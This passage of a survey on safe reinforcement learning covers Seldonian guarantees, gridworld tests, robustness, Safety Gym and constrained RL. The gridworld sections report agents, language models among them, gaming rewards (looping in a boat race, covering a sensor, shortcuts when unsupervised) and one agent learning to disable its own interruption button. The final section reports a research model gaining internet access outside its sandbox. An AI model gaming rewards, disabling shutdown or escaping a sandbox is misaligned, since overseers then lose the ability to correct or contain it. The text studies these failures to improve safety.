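The earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), makes clear that the approach does not address behaviour the user never considered. In the insulin experiment, for example, the algorithm often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, because g covered only low blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues changed g to forbid any increase in that time, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This answer was correct because each of the 27 ranges either broke the new limit or reduced the return.

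The data must also represent the conditions in which people will use the solution. A month of records from a patient who sits at a desk is poor evidence about the same patient training for a marathon. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists later work on this problem, including algorithms for environments that keep changing, for cities with different populations and for deliberately corrupted data. Researchers have also produced machine-checked proofs of some of the guarantees, which can confirm that the statistics are right but not that the data are representative.

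For a learning agent, the most serious limit is that the test comes after the data collection. The algorithm can't compare settings unless the patient has tried several, and the doctor's range included some that often caused hypoglycaemia. The simulated patient spent months on randomly chosen doses, and the guarantee is only that the next policy is unlikely to be worse than those doses. It doesn't limit the risk of the exploration itself.

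Repeated learning also weakens the guarantee. If a pump updated its settings ten times with a δ of 5% each time, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one harmful update could be as high as 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a δ of about 0.5% for each update, so the pump would need more data before each one.

### Teammates, language models and gradual exploration

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that work with unfamiliar partners, such as warehouse robots running another company's software. The algorithm needs recorded data, a list of candidate policies and a list of ways partners might behave. It infers from the records which kind of partner it has, which makes its estimates less noisy than those from importance sampling alone. The estimates remain correct on average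 even if this inference is wrong, as long as the policy that produced the records is known. But the method assumes that partners don't react to the agent's choices, which is unlikely to hold for people who see a robot coming towards them.

Language models are a harder case, because nobody can measure the harm in a response as directly as blood sugar. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use human judgements to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a limit. They test the result on prompts they had set aside and return it only if a t-test bound on its average harm score is within the limit.

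With δ at 0.1, none of 30 trials produced a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects models that break the limit.

The choice of g is a bigger concern because it limits only an average, so many harmless answers can make up for a few very harmful ones. The harm model is also trained only on comparisons between pairs of responses. Adding 10 to all its scores would fit those comparisons equally well, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to any definite amount of harm. The guarantee also assumes that people's prompts don't change after training, a weakness Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Users may reword requests to get around safeguards.

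Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal more directly with harm during data collection. They start from a policy that is already safe enough and limit how far each new policy can depart from it:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the situation, a is now an action, and a larger β allows a bigger departure from the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy sends a robot through the lobby 10% of the time and the new one would do so 80% of the time. The combined policy uses the lobby 33% of the time if β is 1, and 50% if β is 2. The algorithm starts with a very small β and raises it while the estimated risk stays within the user's limit. The estimate is based on reweighted data from earlier policies and includes an allowance for one worst-case result. The agent can then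 collect new data with the combined policy and repeat the process.

Their guarantee applies to the average risk over possible data sets, apart from a small error term. With a limit of 5%, it would allow a risk of 10% on half of the data sets and none on the rest. A Seldonian requirement with the same limit and a δ of 0.1 would forbid this, but it would allow disaster to be certain on one data set in ten, which the limit on the average would forbid.

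In a simulated task based on designing biological molecules, a language model proposed sequences, some of which were infeasible. Without the method, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. With that share limited to somewhat above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. An infeasible sequence in this task harms nobody, and such a loose limit would be useless for insulin. In three other experiments, on choosing which data to learn from, the method kept violations within a 20% limit. All of these tests used approximate weights because the exact ones take too long to compute, so the proof does not fully cover them.

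## Test worlds with changing conditions: safety as robustness

A policy that is safe under one set of conditions can become dangerous under another, as García and Fernández found when they tripled the noise in their simulated car's steering. Many researchers therefore treat robustness as part of safety. A robust agent still behaves acceptably when conditions differ from those in training or when an adversary interferes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds for robustness and several other safety properties.

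Each world is a grid of at most 10 × 10 squares. The agent moves one square at a time and loses a point per step. In many of the worlds it earns 50 points for reaching a goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

### Reward and hidden performance

Leike and colleagues score the agent in two ways. The reward function, R, gives the rewards the agent learns from. The performance function, R*, measures what the designers want, including safe behaviour, and the agent never sees it. If the two functions differ, the task is a specification problem, because the reward leaves out part of what the designers want. If they are identical but something else makes the task hard to do reliably, it is a robustness problem.

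In one specification problem, the agent can reach the goal by a short path over a forbidden tile or a long path around it. Stepping on the tile costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. R* deducts the 30 points every time. On the map in Gallego's *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short path takes three steps and the long one nine. An agent that maximises reward takes the long path when the supervisor is there, for 41 points, and the short one otherwise, for 47. Its average reward is 44, but its average performance is 29, because R* gives 17 for each unsupervised shortcut. An agent that always took the long path would score 41 on both.

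Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, using what were then recent neural-network algorithms. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. In a boat race that gave 3 points for each arrow tile entered in the right direction, they went back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. In a garden where the reward depended on how many tomato plants looked watered, they learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. Leike and colleagues expected these failures because neither algorithm could work out what its designers wanted beyond the reward.

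### Moving lava and an island

The lava world is a robustness problem. The agent learns to reach a goal by going around a lake of lava, and then must do the same in a world where the edge of the lava has moved up or down by one square. It could succeed by observing where the lava is and reacting to it, or by learning a route that stays well away from it.

After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the changed world and A2C averaged −78.5. They sometimes ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The averages don't show how often they fell into the lava. An agent that falls in loses about 50 points, so if it does so within a few steps it scores around −55, while one that harmlessly bumps into a wall for 100 steps scores −100. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that does nothing may score below one that reaches its goal unsafely,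 because R* measures task performance as well as safety.

In the island world, a robot has to reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water, and it is supposed to keep that distance above zero even while learning. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could handle a separate constraint, so both ignored it.

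Leike and colleagues class the island as a robustness problem because R and R* are identical there. But a trained agent that goes straight to the goal gets a perfect score, however often it entered the water during training. Neither function includes the requirement to stay dry while learning, so Leike and colleagues had to count the violations separately. For a learning agent, the island is therefore closer to a specification problem.

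### Language models in the same worlds

The scores of Rainbow and A2C are now mainly of historical interest. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the worlds. Each model saw the map, its recent moves and the moves it could make, but no description of the goal, the rewards or the dangers. The table shows the models' average scores without training on the task.

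| Model | Island | Lava | Absent supervisor, reward | Absent supervisor, performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Approximate maximum | 45 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All four models nearly solved the island at the first attempt. They could recognise the water and the goal from the map, so they didn't have to learn about water by falling into it.

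They did much worse in the lava world. One successful episode earned 40 points and one fall scored −55. If those scores are typical, GPT-5-mini reached the goal about a fifth of the time and Qwen3-235B-Thinking about half the time. In the fall, GPT-5-mini had miscounted the columns and moved up because it believed it was below a gap in the lava. Rainbow and A2C had a different weakness, which was relying on the layout they were trained on. These models had no training on that layout and misread the current one. Larger and newer models may well read it better.

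Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between reward and performance in the last two columns as a form of reward hacking. But the untrained models had no access to the rewards, so they may have taken the shortest path without information that the tile was forbidden.

The evidence is stronger for four smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) that Çağatan and Zhao trained by reinforcement learning in four of the worlds. These models showed no such gap before training. Afterwards, the largest one earned a reward of about 40 in the absent supervisor world, but its performance was only about 25. In the boat race, the two largest models collected about 22 points by going back and forth, and their performance ended near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in the absent supervisor world but didn't prevent it.

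Training did solve the lava world. This fits the argument by Leike and colleagues that robustness problems tend to correct themselves, because a more robust agent earns more reward, while a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it. They conclude that safety research should probably prioritise specification problems. The island is an exception. Its reward and performance agree, but most of the trained models learned to head for the water. An agent that drowns quickly loses only a few points, whereas one that wanders for 50 steps without finding the goal loses 50. The largest model learned to reach the goal reliably in one training run, and no other run achieved this.

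An agent can do better on specification problems if it receives some information about R*. Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, without explaining the danger, and had them write rules for themselves after every three episodes. In the absent supervisor world, Gemini's median performance in the last round was 41, the best possible, compared with 17 with only a fixed prompt. Claude was less consistent, with a median of 25. The warnings came from R*, so someone still had to recognise which steps were dangerous.

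Gallego also argues that agents that reflect on reward alone use reflection to justify reward hacking. The main example is the boat race, where Claude began with safe laps but two rounds later was going in the wrong direction. Its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so this looks more like bad reasoning than a successful hack.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a harder test, a grid game in which a language model has to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. The model is shown only the squares around it, sometimes incorrectly. Hazards spread, the reliability of its moves can change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps it may be moved to a different position. The best success rates were 50% on a 6 × 6 grid, 42% on 8 × 8 and 38% on 10 × 10, all by Gemini 3 models. GPT-5.2 reached 48%, 40% and 26%.

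These results don't isolate the effect of changing conditions, because the game also has hidden rules and unreliable sensors. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many of them probably came before the first scheduled change.

### The best return in the worst possible world

Robustness has a standard mathematical definition, which Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the robust Markov decision process. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of ways the world might work. The agent looks for the policy whose expected return is highest in the world that suits it least:

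$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ E\left[G \mid \pi, P\right]$$

G is the return, and P gives the probability of each result of each action in one possible world.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 6 steps along the edge of some lava, or in 10 steps by a wider route. The lava may be where it was in training, or it may be one square closer. If it is closer, an agent on the edge route falls in at the second step.

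| Route | Lava in the old place | Lava one square closer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 44 | −52 | −52 |
| Wide | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The robust choice is the wide route. An agent that maximised its average return over the two worlds would need an estimate of p, the probability that the lava had moved. Its average return on the edge route would be 44 − 96p, so it would take that route if p was below 1 in 24. The robust choice doesn't depend on p, which is useful when nobody can estimate it.

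The criterion takes the worst case over worlds but averages over chance outcomes within each world. This makes it less strict than the worst-case return in the earlier example from Heger, which considers every possible run of events. If the agent had a 1% chance of slipping into the lava on the wide route, the expected return there would fall from 40 to about 39, and the robust agent would still choose that route. A robust policy can therefore cause rare disasters in every world, including the one it was trained in.

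The result also depends on which worlds the designer includes. If the lava might be two squares closer, the wide route might fail too. If the set includes every conceivable world, every policy will do badly in at least one of them, so the criterion is little help in choosing a policy. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe a practical approach, which is to train a second policy that alters the world to reduce the agent's return. The two policies take turns learning, but this works only if neither becomes much stronger than the other.

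An agent that is robust to one kind of change may be fragile under another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with published results for programs that control a simulated robot hand using camera images. The table gives success rates in per cent, first under training conditions and then under the harder version of each change.

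| Program | Training | New colours | Moving background | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |

PIE-G copes better with new colours and moving backgrounds, while SGQN copes better with a new camera position, so neither program is more robust overall. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a method robust should say which parts of the task changed, and how. The training figures are estimates read from published graphs, but the differences between the two programs are too large for estimation errors to matter.

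### Robust but unsafe, safe but fragile

In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agents based on language models, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) call robustness "often necessary but not sufficient for safety". An agent can reliably do something its designers never wanted. It may exploit a gap in its reward, as in the boat race, or keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. If the coffee robot reads private papers on people's desks, making it work equally well in poor light makes the problem worse.

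Another of the gridworlds shows that the mathematical definition can itself favour unsafe behaviour. The direct route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of interruption. If that happens, it has to stay there until the episode ends, with a return of −100. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues want the agent to leave the button alone, because people may need to stop it. With the route lengths that Gallego gives, 8 and 12 steps, the returns are:

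| Route | No interruption | Attempted interruption | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −100 |
| Past the button | 38 | 38 | 38 |

If we treat the two columns as two possible worlds, pressing the button is both the robust policy and the one with the highest average return. A2C learned to press it, which made the agent robust to interruption by its own off switch. Rainbow, whose learning rule ignores interruptions, was indifferent to the button.

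Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance in varied conditions, obedience to constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and acceptance of human intervention. They regard the first as similar to robustness and combine all four in their own definition. In the example above, the first and last conflict, because pressing the button makes performance more consistent by preventing intervention. A designer who wants both has to decide which takes priority.

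*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes the opposite case, an agent that is safe but fragile. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid, then put obstacles across its best route. Without protection, the agent ran into them. A shield that replaced any unsafe move with a stop prevented collisions but left the agent permanently stuck in front of the obstacles. Jin and colleagues then let the agent recalculate the value of nearby moves, accounting for what the shield would block. The agent went round in a loop when it considered only the current move, but looking one step further ahead let it find a way around the obstacles without retraining.

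The agent that stopped was useless but safe, so an agent can be safe without performing its task robustly. But it was safe only because its shield recognised the new obstacles and stopping was harmless. Whatever prevents the harm needs to be robust. Qi and colleagues similarly warn that a safe specification can fail in practice because of noisy observations or broken tools.

Safe behaviour can also depend on a mistake. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden score in the off-switch world, but Çağatan and Zhao found that it had misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect and walked into it. A clearer label alone might have changed its behaviour.

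Researchers also disagree about whether resistance to attack belongs to safety. Leike and colleagues include it under robustness, with a test in which an opponent predicts the agent's choices and hides the reward elsewhere. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* puts natural changes in conditions under safety and deliberate attacks under security, because they need different defences. A checksum, for example, reveals accidental damage to a message, but an attacker can change the message and recalculate the checksum, so protection against attack requires a secret key. This is a good reason to test for the two separately, but the distinction matters less to people harmed by an agent, since a robot that runs into someone can cause the same injury whether the floor was wet or an attacker had changed its map.

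As with CVaR, it is better to apply the worst case to a safety cost C, such as the number of collisions, than to the return. With a limit of d, the requirement is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ E\left[C \mid \pi, P\right] \le d$$

If the limit is one collision per 100 deliveries, a coffee robot that averages 0.5 on dry floors and 3 on wet ones fails. It would pass if it refused to move on wet floors, though it would deliver less coffee. A limit can also cover disabling an off switch, so that a higher return no longer justifies it.

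For the limit to hold during training, the set of possible worlds must include the real one before the agent has explored it. A designer who knows little about the real world has to make the set large, and the agent may then find no action it can safely try.

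## Safety Gym: counting every error made during training

Leike and colleagues had to count separately how often their island agents stepped into the water while learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes a count of errors during training in every test. Ray and colleagues, who built it, treat safety as keeping expected harm within a limit set by a person, both during training and afterwards.

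### A budget for harm

The mathematical form of this definition is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The constrained version adds a cost, which the agent receives separately from the reward. In Safety Gym, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

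Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and $c_t$ is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the error limit d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot could act unsafely 2.5% of the time and still meet the limit. Unlike in the chemical tank, an error doesn't end the episode, so errors can add up.

An agent gains nothing by reducing its cost below the limit d. Ray and colleagues think this suits safety requirements because there is generally a point beyond which further reductions don't make a system meaningfully safer. That may be true of a speed limit, but an agent that has five collisions is still safer than one that has 25.

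A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, as with the chemical tank, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't require the agent to stay within any limit while it is learning.

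Sometimes no fixed penalty works at all, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position*. Suppose a robot has three possible policies and may take at most two unsafe steps per episode on average:

| Policy | Return | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 14 | 2 |
| Reckless | 20 | 4 |

The moderate policy is the best of the three that meets the limit. But it beats the careful policy only if the penalty per unsafe step is below 2, and it beats the reckless one only if the penalty is above 3. With any fixed penalty, the robot will therefore be either too cautious or too dangerous. (It could also toss a coin before each episode to choose between careful and reckless. That would meet the limit on average, with a return of 15, but would be little comfort to anyone nearby on a reckless day.)

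Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties make developers less accountable, because lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, while raising a stated limit is visibly a decision to accept more harm. They accept that penalties suit preferences that people are willing to trade against performance.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let the algorithm adjust it. They combine the expected return $J_r$ and the expected total cost $J_c$ in one expression:

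$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

The multiplier λ is the current penalty for each unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to increase L, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\right)$$

Suppose d is 25 and the step size α is 0.01. If the agent averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, the penalty rises by 0.35 each round. If the average later falls to 15, the penalty falls by 0.1 each round, and training can put more weight on the task.

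A Lagrangian method deals with the problem of choosing a penalty by adjusting the penalty and the policy together. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm also searched for the right weight, but it relearned the policy after each change. The Lagrangian method doesn't keep the agent within the limit during training, though, because the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded it.

### The cost rate and its weakness

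Ray and colleagues measure safety during learning by the cost rate, the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

With a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, the target is a rate of 0.025. The measure counts every unsafe step in training, even in episodes that stay within the limit, so an agent can't improve its score by behaving well only in a separate test. Because the measure is a rate, researchers can use it to compare training runs of different lengths.

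The main weakness of the cost rate, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge, is that an unstable run can score as well as a steady one. An agent that alternates between 0 and 50 unsafe steps per episode has the same cost rate as one that always takes 25. A long run can also hide a bad start. If an agent takes 160 unsafe steps in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each of the next 9,000, its cost rate is 0.025, the same as if it had taken 25 in every episode.

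Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. They reason that a long violation is usually worse than several brief ones. In one of their tasks, an agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. Two algorithms had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training their longest violations lasted about 20% and 50% of an episode respectively.

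Measuring the length of violations can also make an algorithm look safer than it is. In three of the four versions of the task, one algorithm had the shortest violations late in training because it went straight through the forbidden zone, which was the quickest way across. Its final policy had a cost of about 9 per episode, above the limit of 5. A short violation can also be severe, as when a robot hits someone at full speed.

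### What the robots gave up for safety

Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Depending on the task and level, the robot has to avoid dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route. Nine more environments have no hazards, so that researchers can check whether an agent can learn the task.

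Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that improve a policy in small steps, each in an unconstrained and a Lagrangian version. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update and is designed to satisfy the constraint throughout training. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three runs in each, relative to unconstrained PPO. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

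| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian agents were safer but lost most of their return. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was about 70% lower than ordinary TRPO's, and its cost rate was 74% lower. It reduced cost much less during training than in its final policies, which nearly met the limit. CPO kept more of the return but broke the limit in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any that meets it, so by their rule CPO did worse despite its higher return.

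That ranking may not hold elsewhere. Eckel and colleagues found that CPO had a lower cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven of their tasks, three of which came from a successor to Safety Gym. Both teams used only three runs per task, and Ray and colleagues warn that their settings may not show any algorithm at its best.

The amount of return lost to the safety constraint also depended on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian's relative return was 0.565 with Point, 0.374 with Car and only 0.054 with Doggo. Doggo could learn to walk without a constraint, but with one it learned almost nothing useful, and its cost rate was still 28% of PPO's.

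Even an agent that met the target cost rate of 0.025 would make many errors during training. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, which allows 250,000 unsafe steps in each run, and Doggo trained for 100 million, which allows 2.5 million. Few real robots would survive that many. Ray and colleagues point out that agents trained with standard methods that neither store past experience nor learn a model of the world must keep having accidents to learn about them.

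### Limits per episode, per step and on probability

Safety Gym limits the average total cost of an episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this with six other kinds of limit. The choice of limit can decide which of two agents counts as safe. Suppose one coffee robot has 50 collisions in one delivery out of every 100 and none in the others, while another has a single collision in every second delivery. Both average 0.5 collisions per delivery, so a limit on the average treats them the same.

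| Limit | 50 collisions in 1% of deliveries | One collision in 50% of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at most one collision per delivery | Met | Met |
| A collision in at most 5% of deliveries | Met | Broken |
| Never more than one collision in a delivery | Broken | Met |
| No collision at any step | Broken | Broken |

Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on the probability of entering an error state corresponds to the second row, and the gas turbine requirement corresponds to the last. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring limits to hold with certainty usually makes agents safer but reduces their return.

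Some limits can be converted into others. A limit on the total cost of every episode becomes a limit on each step if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget η:

$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c_t, \qquad \eta_0 = d$$

An agent that has used 20 of its 25 permitted errors has five left, and it meets the limit as long as no step costs more than the remaining budget. (With discounting, the formula also divides by the discount factor at each step.)

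Limiting the average number of errors also limits the probability of making any, because the probability of at least one error is never greater than the average number. A robot that averages at most 0.05 collisions per delivery will have a collision in at most 5% of deliveries. But the limit on the average is stricter. It would rule out the robot with 50 collisions in 1% of deliveries, which meets the 5% limit but averages 0.5 collisions per delivery.

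Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that limits per episode suit totals such as energy use, but that preventing accidents requires limits at every step. When an episode has thousands of steps and a limit close to zero, an agent often either stops improving or breaks the limit, partly because it is hard to tell which actions were to blame. Checking only the immediate cost of each step isn't enough either, since the agent, like the turbine with too much humming, may already be unable to avoid a later accident. They therefore limit the expected future cost from every state the agent visits.

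### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Critics object that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the problem of stating what people want. A designer who can't write a complete reward function may not be able to write a complete cost function either, and the agent may do any harm that the cost function leaves out. For example, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task includes a vase that the robot can hit without any cost, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still have no recorded safety violations.

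Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn from human preferences, since these methods can learn a cost function as well as a reward function. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against hitting people applies to almost any job, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

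This is a good argument for keeping cost apart from reward, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Some rules don't transfer well, such as a rule against touching people, which would suit a delivery robot but not one that helps patients out of bed. Safety Gym also can't test whether costs are easier to learn, because the simulator supplies them. Saunders and colleagues' blocker learned from a person which actions were catastrophic, but an agent in Road Runner found a dangerous strategy that the blocker didn't recognise. Like penalties, constraints don't solve the specification problem, but they at least require the designer to write down separately what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable.

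### Fewer violations during training

Many later researchers have tried to make Lagrangian methods steadier. The multiplier depends on the sum of all past violations, so it reacts slowly. In the earlier example, ten rounds with 60 unsafe steps per episode would add 3.5 to the penalty. If the average then fell to 20, the penalty would take 70 rounds to return to its old value. The agent may be too cautious during those rounds, and it may become unsafe again once the penalty is low.

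In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a different team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reduces this delay with a technique from control engineering. Their algorithm estimates how other influences, such as noise and changes in the policy, affect the cost, and corrects the penalty for them. It also starts with a limit close to the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it to the real one. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and the average cost by 67%. But the loose starting limit allows violations early in training, when an agent is most likely to commit them.

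*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each state, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. This can make the instability worse, because the neural network that estimates the multipliers may also penalise safe places near the hazard. The method therefore adds an immediate response to violations to make up for the multipliers' delay.

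Other work aims for no violations, but often only in the final policy. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in cost, which leaves some freedom to improve the return. They prove that, for small, idealised problems, the agent ends up with the best return possible at zero cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a relaxed requirement, which allows the learned policy to break its limit slightly, from a strict one, which doesn't. An agent can meet even the strict requirement after a dangerous period of training.

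*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that may be unsafe during an initial phase, while it estimates how its environment works, but with high probability every later policy is safe. The total violation therefore has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the length of training. The average violation per episode shrinks as training continues, but this doesn't reduce the harm done in the first phase.

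### Staying within the limit from the first episode

To prevent violations from the start, the algorithm has to react before the agent reaches the limit. One way is to replace the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier:

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\left(d - J_c(\pi)\right)$$

Here η is a small positive weight. As the cost approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. With η at 1, the expression falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of cost when the cost is 10 units below the limit, and at a rate of 10 when it is 0.1 below. The barrier works only if the first policy is already within the limit and the algorithm changes the policy in steps too small to take the cost past it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this idea for language models. It requires every policy that runs during training, including those used only to explore,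 to meet all the limits on harmful output.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also start from a safe policy, which may be poor at the task, and use it as a fallback. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then switches to the fallback. The agent may take the action only if

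$$\text{cost so far} + \text{pessimistic future cost} < d$$

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent has already used 12. If the estimated future cost is 10, the agent can go ahead, but if the estimate is 15, the fallback policy takes over. The actual formula also discounts later costs. The agent practises in a learned model of the world, where an episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over. This encourages it to find policies that earn more reward without needing the fallback.

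SOOPER stayed within its limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, even though the fallback policies came from simulations with different physics. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyre obstacles. On average over five runs, the car stayed within its limit, and by the end it earned roughly twice the reward of the policy it started with.

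*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which requires the agent to meet its limit in several possible models of the world, includes a similar test with a race car. The limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a hard crash counted for more than a light touch, unlike in Safety Gym. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit in three runs. When the algorithm applied the limit only to an average prediction of the energy loss, the car lost more energy in collisions during training.

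These are much better results for a learning agent than Safety Gym's, but both cars started with prior knowledge. One had a policy from a simulator, and the other had recordings of real drives. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that some such knowledge is necessary, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the world works. Both methods also assume that someone returns the agent to a starting position after each episode. Their guarantees apply to the expected cost of an episode, so a policy could stay within the budget and still cause a rare but serious crash.

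## Language-model agents: harm done in training and undesirable behaviour learned from it

The race cars had to avoid only collisions, which engineers could measure. A language-model agent can do harm in far more ways. It is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service, and it acts by writing commands that a program carries out. The commands consist of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token commands. Most are gibberish, but nobody could list the harmful ones or the states they lead to.

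Deleting a folder is routine if the user has a copy but may be disastrous otherwise. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can turn a harmless request into an unsafe operation through steps that each look plausible, and that a single wrong step, such as entering a password, can do irreversible harm. An error budget like Safety Gym's offers little protection if one of the permitted errors sends a customer database to a stranger.

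Developers can limit the damage during training by using a sandbox, a closed-off computer system where deleting a file harms nobody. This works only if the agent stays inside. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access, as the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Training an agent to refuse

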